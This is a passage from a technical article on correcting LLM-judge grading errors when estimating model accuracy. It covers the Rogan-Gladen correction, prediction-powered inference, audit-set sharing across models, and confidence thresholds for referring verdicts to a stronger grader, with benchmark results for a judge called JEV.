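| Raw share accepted | 42 ± 1.0 | 77 ± 0.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20 ± 10.1 | 80 ± 3.5 |
| Plain PPI | 20 ± 6.4 | 80 ± 3.2 |
| The 200 labels alone | 20 ± 5.5 | 80 ± 5.5 |
| PPI++ | 20 ± 4.9 | 80 ± 2.9 |

With the weaker verifier, both the Rogan-Gladen correction and plain PPI do worse than the 200 labels alone. PPI++ does slightly better than the labels because it sets λ to about 0.39. With the stronger verifier, λ is about 0.80 and the margin falls by almost half.

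The same formula works with the probability of "correct" in place of the verdict. Miscalibration then widens the interval but does not bias the estimate, because the audit measures and removes the average error. Yeste and Rosso combined Platt-scaled probabilities with labelled documents from each language in this way and detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for simple counts. But with only about six labelled documents per language, PPI did worse than simple counts.

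Small audits limit the method in general. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes a software package that does not apply PPI with fewer than 15 human labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that most versions also assume the choice of which responses to label does not depend on earlier results, so an evaluator who labels more responses wherever recent labels were surprising needs a version designed for adaptive labelling.

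### When the labels alone are enough

An evaluator with 200 labeled answers could simply report the share that are correct. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction has a lower variance than that share, assuming unlimited verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and even then the variance is lower only over a range of accuracies, which is 17% to 83% when both are 0.9. For the verifier with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the correction does not lower the variance at any accuracy.

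They then tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None of the seven met the condition, so using the same labels for human-only evaluation would have given a more precise result. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark.

The Arena result is limited evidence about answer grading, because people often disagree about which response is better and no judge can match their votes closely. Error rates can be far lower when a verifier has a reference answer and an exact rule. In the solar-cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3% false rejects and 0.1% false accepts. At those rates, and with unlimited verdicts, the corrected score would be as precise as one from a human-only evaluation that used about 29 times as many labels.

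The result also depends on the choice of correction. Dorner and colleagues show that PPI++ with the best λ never has a higher variance than the labels alone. With unlimited verdicts, it is worth as much as multiplying the number of labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. For the two verifiers in the table, the factors are 1.3 and 3.7. Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor when it is below 0.2. The weaker verifier, at 0.24, falls in between.

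In practice λ has to be estimated, which can cancel a small gain. Chen and colleagues applied the methods to three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 41 to 49 labels each. The average 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. The judges were too weak for PPI++ to improve on the labels alone, which by the standard formula would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points.

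Verifiers can also give only limited help in evaluating the strongest models. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. This limit applies mainly to grading without a reference answer, because a verifier that has one doesn't need to solve the problem itself.

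### Two models, one audit set

An evaluator comparing models can audit one model's responses and use the results to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to every model's score, provided the verifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all of them. If the verifier's error rates differ between models, the correction can magnify the effect of that difference on the scores.

Suppose models A and B are both 80% accurate, and the verifier's specificity is 0.7 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.9 for A but 0.8 for B, which writes its answers in less familiar forms. The raw scores are 78% and 70%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 80% for A and (0.70 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 67% for B. The models are equally good, but the correction has turned a false gap of 8 points into one of 13. For a model with true accuracy s, the error is

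[s × Δu − (1 − s) × Δv] / J

where Δu and Δv are the model's own sensitivity and specificity minus the shared values, and J comes from the shared values. The smaller J is, the more the mismatch grows.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found an extreme case among the 717 biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had to decide whether the reasoning in each response led to the correct answer, without seeing the response's final answer letter or a reference answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for the audit and the rest for the test. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points.

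| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's audit labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

An evaluator with one shared audit set would have concluded with high confidence that the better model was far worse. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction attributed Gemma's lower acceptance rate to more wrong answers, then magnified the error by dividing it by a J of 0.38. Auditing each model separately removed the false confidence, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma, too low for a useful Rogan-Gladen estimate. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly with the same total number of labels as the shared audit,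 although its interval did not contain the true difference.

PPI++ has the same problem when models share an audit set. Fiedler shows that an unbiased version would need λ = 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction. He recommends estimating sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, and treating a clear difference in J as a strong warning against sharing. Sharing can still be unsafe when there is no clear difference. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher than the other model's. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

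Yeste and Rosso found the same problem in a different task. When they corrected counts for manifestos and news using the same error rates, the differences between the two were 2.6 to 3.9 times too large, because the classifier's false-positive rate differed between them. For one value, that rate was 8.1% in manifestos and 2.8% in news.

Raw scores can rank models correctly even when every score is far off. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts put the accuracy of Gemma and Qwen at about 70%, but their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The errors were almost equal, so the raw difference between the models, 2.5 points, was close to the true 2.6. In such cases, correcting the scores can make the ranking worse by adding sampling error. When Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores matched the human ranking exactly in 86% of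 trials and the corrected scores in 46%. But with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never matched it exactly, and the corrected scores did in 37% of trials.

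## Accepting confident verdicts and referring the rest

An evaluator can accept a verifier's verdict when its confidence reaches a threshold and refer the other responses to a stronger grader, which may be a more expensive model or a person. The stronger grader's verdict replaces the verifier's. This rule saves money if the verifier makes most of its errors with low confidence. It can't correct errors made with high confidence, because those responses never reach the stronger grader. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, trace the rule to older work on classifiers with a "reject option".

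### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let C be the cost of accepting a wrong verdict and R the cost of a referral. Accepting a verdict with calibrated confidence p costs (1 − p)C on average. If the second grader is always right, referring it costs R, so accepting is cheaper when

p > 1 − R/C

The threshold is 0.9 if accepting a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as making a referral, and 0.95 if it is twenty times as bad.

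Errors can also be worse for one verdict than for another. With two grades, if a false accept is as bad as ten referrals and a false reject is as bad as four, the evaluator should accept "correct" verdicts with a probability above 0.9 and "wrong" verdicts with a probability above 0.75.

The second grader can also be wrong. If they are right with probability a on responses like this one, a referral reduces the expected cost of errors by (a − p)C and is worthwhile only if that exceeds R. Suppose C is ten times R, the verifier's confidence p is 0.8, and the second grader is right 85% of the time. The referral then saves 0.05 × 10R = 0.5R, which is less than R, so the evaluator should accept the verdict even though p is below 0.9, the threshold that would apply if the second grader were always right.

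### Coverage and accepted error

Coverage is the share of verdicts that the evaluator accepts, and accepted error is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers accepted error. The table shows this for Laya, the small model for business records, on the 1,000 held-out decisions in Nandakishore's study.

| Coverage | Accepted error |
|---|---|
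| 100% | 23.6% |
| 90% | 20.0% |
| 75% | 16.1% |
| 50% | 9.2% |
| 25% | 2.4% |

If people handle the referrals, their time may determine the coverage. A team that can check 250 of 1,000 responses would check the 250 with the lowest confidence, and the error rate among the other 750 would here be 16.1%.

Accepted error is an average over all accepted verdicts, while the cost calculation applies to each verdict separately. A calibrated verifier with a threshold of 0.9 has an accepted error below 10%, because many accepted verdicts have a confidence well above 0.9. An evaluator who only needs accepted error to stay below 10% can therefore use a lower threshold.

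The error rate of the whole procedure is

coverage × accepted error + (1 − coverage) × second grader's error on referred responses

The last term is usually higher than the second grader's overall error rate, because the referred responses tend to be hard for both graders.

### What the JEV study measured

TypeSafe released JEV, the judge that returns label probabilities and no text, in September 2026. Li and colleagues tested whether they could use its confidence to decide which verdicts to refer to GPT-6 Astra. In a sample of 120 judgements, JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements and took a median of 0.15 seconds, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

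The study compared JEV with fourteen language models, from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-6, and two reward models. The language models had to output a probability for every label without explaining their verdict. The main set of 5,172 judgements included 1,850 pairs of responses from RewardBench and JudgeBench, 3,000 HaluEval answers to check against supplied evidence, and 172 easy controls.

The other 150 judgements are the most relevant here. Each judge received a multiple-choice question, the reference answer and a model's reply, and decided whether the reply's final answer was correct, incorrect or missing. The labels were "correct" for 99 replies, "incorrect" for 25 and "no answer" for 26. JEV agreed with 94.0% of the labels and GPT-6 with 96.7%, with macro-F1 scores of 0.923 and 0.947. The difference in agreement is four replies, and its 95% interval includes zero. It is unclear who labelled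 the replies.

The next table gives the results on the public benchmarks. Error AUROC measures how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

| Benchmark | Judge | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | JEV | 92.5% | 0.113 | 0.01 | 0.875 |
| RewardBench | GPT-6 | 92.5% | 0.115 | 0.03 | 0.894 |
| JudgeBench | JEV | 78.6% | 0.297 | 0.03 | 0.745 |
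| JudgeBench | GPT-6 | 93.1% | 0.095 | 0.02 | 0.907 |
| HaluEval | JEV | 87.3% | 0.196 | 0.07 | 0.827 |
| HaluEval | GPT-6 | 88.4% | 0.213 | 0.10 | 0.831 |

JEV's better Brier score on HaluEval is probably due to wrong labels. On 240 answers with corrected labels, GPT-6 did better, scoring 0.032 to JEV's 0.062. JEV did about as well as GPT-6 when the judge could find the verdict in the text, but it was 14.3 points less accurate on mathematics and 27.6 points less accurate on logic puzzles, where the judge had to work out the answer.

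JEV's confidence still helped predict whether its verdicts were right. Across the three benchmarks, it was right on 55.1% of the 214 items with confidence below 0.6 and on 97.8% of the 2,332 items with confidence 1. At 0.9 or above, JEV was right on 94.7% of items and GPT-6 on 94.4%, so referring those items to GPT-6 would not have improved accuracy. Below 0.9, JEV was right on 67.7% and GPT-6 on 75.0%. By the cost formula, referring all items below 0.9 is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict costs at least 14 times as much as a referral.

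Evaluators also need to check which number a threshold applies to. Li and colleagues use the largest label probability as the confidence, but JEV also returns its own confidence score. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula for K labels:

score = (largest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With three labels, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.93, so the same threshold would refer more responses.

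### Results on held-out pairs

Li and colleagues used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold of 0.9. This was the lowest threshold at which the combined procedure was at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone, and they fixed it before looking at the results on 1,610 other pairs. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and its confidence came from the average of the two probabilities.

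| Held-out pairs | JEV alone | JEV with referral | GPT-6 alone | Referred | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 67% |
| All | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |

The referred pairs included 85% of JEV's errors, which implies an error rate of about 2% among the accepted verdicts. GPT-6 was wrong on roughly one in six of the pairs it received.

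The combined procedure was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7). It uses GPT-6's verdict on referred pairs, so the advantage comes entirely from the accepted pairs, where JEV was right on about 15 more than GPT-6 was. RewardBench accounts for all of this advantage, and some of it may come from wrong labels. In the blinded review of a smaller RewardBench sample, people sided with GPT-6 in 17 of 29 disagreements and with JEV in five. The evidence that the procedure saves fees is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

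The choice of first grader matters too. With GPT-OSS 120B in place of JEV, the same selection method lost 7.4 points on JudgeBench. With GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy stayed within a point of GPT-6's, but so few verdicts had high confidence that grading JudgeBench cost 98% as much as with GPT-6.

These results are about pairwise preference, as is most of the study's evidence for referral. Li and colleagues did not test the rule on the 150 final answers, and JEV made only nine errors there, too few to estimate the error rate among accepted verdicts at different thresholds. The closest evidence comes from HaluEval, where JEV judged single answers. Referring 17% of them, at a threshold of 0.9, gave an accuracy of 88.2% at a fifth of GPT-6's fee, compared with 88.4% for GPT-6. However, Li and colleagues calculated this after seeing the results.

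### Choosing a threshold from a small sample

To choose a threshold, an evaluator needs labelled responses that both graders have judged. For each response, let d be 1 if only the combined procedure is right, −1 if only the second grader is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d estimates how much accuracy the procedure gains or loses compared with using the second grader alone. If the evaluator picks the lowest threshold with an estimated loss of at most two points, the true loss will often be larger, because this rule tends to pick thresholds that happened to do well in the sample.

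Li and colleagues therefore recommend using a lower confidence bound. With n labelled responses and s for the standard deviation of d, a threshold qualifies if

average of d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

In one sample of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 gave an average of −0.02, which exactly meets the simple criterion, but the threshold failed because the lower bound was −0.043. A threshold of 0.95 passed, and with it the procedure lost nothing compared with GPT-6.

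In simulations with 96 labels, the simple criterion led to a loss of more than two points in 44% of draws, compared with 5% for the lower bound. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced this to 0.6%. These draws came from the benchmarks already in the study, so the risk on new material could be higher.

The formula is also unreliable in small samples, because if d is zero for every response, then s is zero and the threshold passes no matter how few labels there are. After 100 labels without a loss, the true share of losses could still be about 3%, by the same rule of thumb as for missed off-task responses. Lowering that limit to 2% would take about 150 labels without a loss.

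Li and colleagues then tested the whole procedure live on two new sets of answer pairs, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. They used 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose the threshold.

| New set | Threshold | JEV alone | JEV with referral | GPT-6 alone | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (400 pairs) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% |
| JudgeBench, Claude responses (170 pairs) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% |

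The procedure matched GPT-6's accuracy on both sets (95% interval for the overall difference −0.7 to 0.7 points) at 75.5% of the cost, but it was hardly faster. A threshold of 0.9 would have reduced the cost to 62% and lost about half a point of accuracy. The pairs cover mathematics, science and programming, but choosing between two answers when one is known to be better is easier than grading a single answer.

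Without a confidence bound, a threshold that meets an error target on one sample can miss it on another. In his study of Laya, Nandakishore chose the lowest threshold that kept the error among accepted verdicts to at most 10% on 1,000 decisions. That threshold was 0.70, where the error was 9.2%. On the 1,000 held-out decisions, the error was 14.0%, at 67% coverage.

He traced the miss to using the same decisions to fit the isotonic calibration map and to choose the threshold. The map had partly overfitted to the wrong decisions and gave them low confidence, so the accepted ones looked safer than they were. Using an upper 95% bound on the accepted error would have ruled out a threshold of 0.70, where the bound was 11.6%, and led to one of 0.80, with an accepted error of 10.1% on the held-out decisions and a coverage of 53%. He suggests fitting the map on one half of the labels and choosing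 the threshold on the other.

### Errors made with high confidence

A threshold works only if wrong verdicts tend to have low confidence, and elaborate writing weakens that link. Li and colleagues tested this with RM-Bench, which presents the same good and bad answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. When both answers had the same style, 3.0% of JEV's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong. When the worse answer was more elaborate, 7.9% were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 restored GPT-6's accuracy on those pairs but meant referring 76% of them.

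When JEV checked 200 longer responses for false claims without a reference answer, its accuracy was 53.5% and its average confidence was 0.91. Its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.498), so no threshold for accepting verdicts could have helped. A reference answer should reduce both problems, but the study did not test JEV's confidence on misleadingly styled responses when it had a reference.

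A second grading model also adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements of whether responses met written criteria. JEV cost a small fraction as much as the other models, and was significantly more accurate in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another four.

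Rao and Callison-Burch then took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets that mostly used rating scales. The other models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the wrong answers 94.8% of the time. Referring uncertain verdicts to the low-priced models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. They conclude that referral mainly saves money.

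Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. On the sets with several human raters, those raters disagreed with one another on 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors. As with Kohli's nine judges, the overlap may be smaller when graders have a reference answer.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors, but JEV's confidence was low on most of those. Where JEV's confidence was 1, the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items. By the benchmark labels, both were wrong on about 50, so sending these items to GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of JEV's errors. To find such errors, an evaluator needs people to check a random sample of the accepted verdicts.
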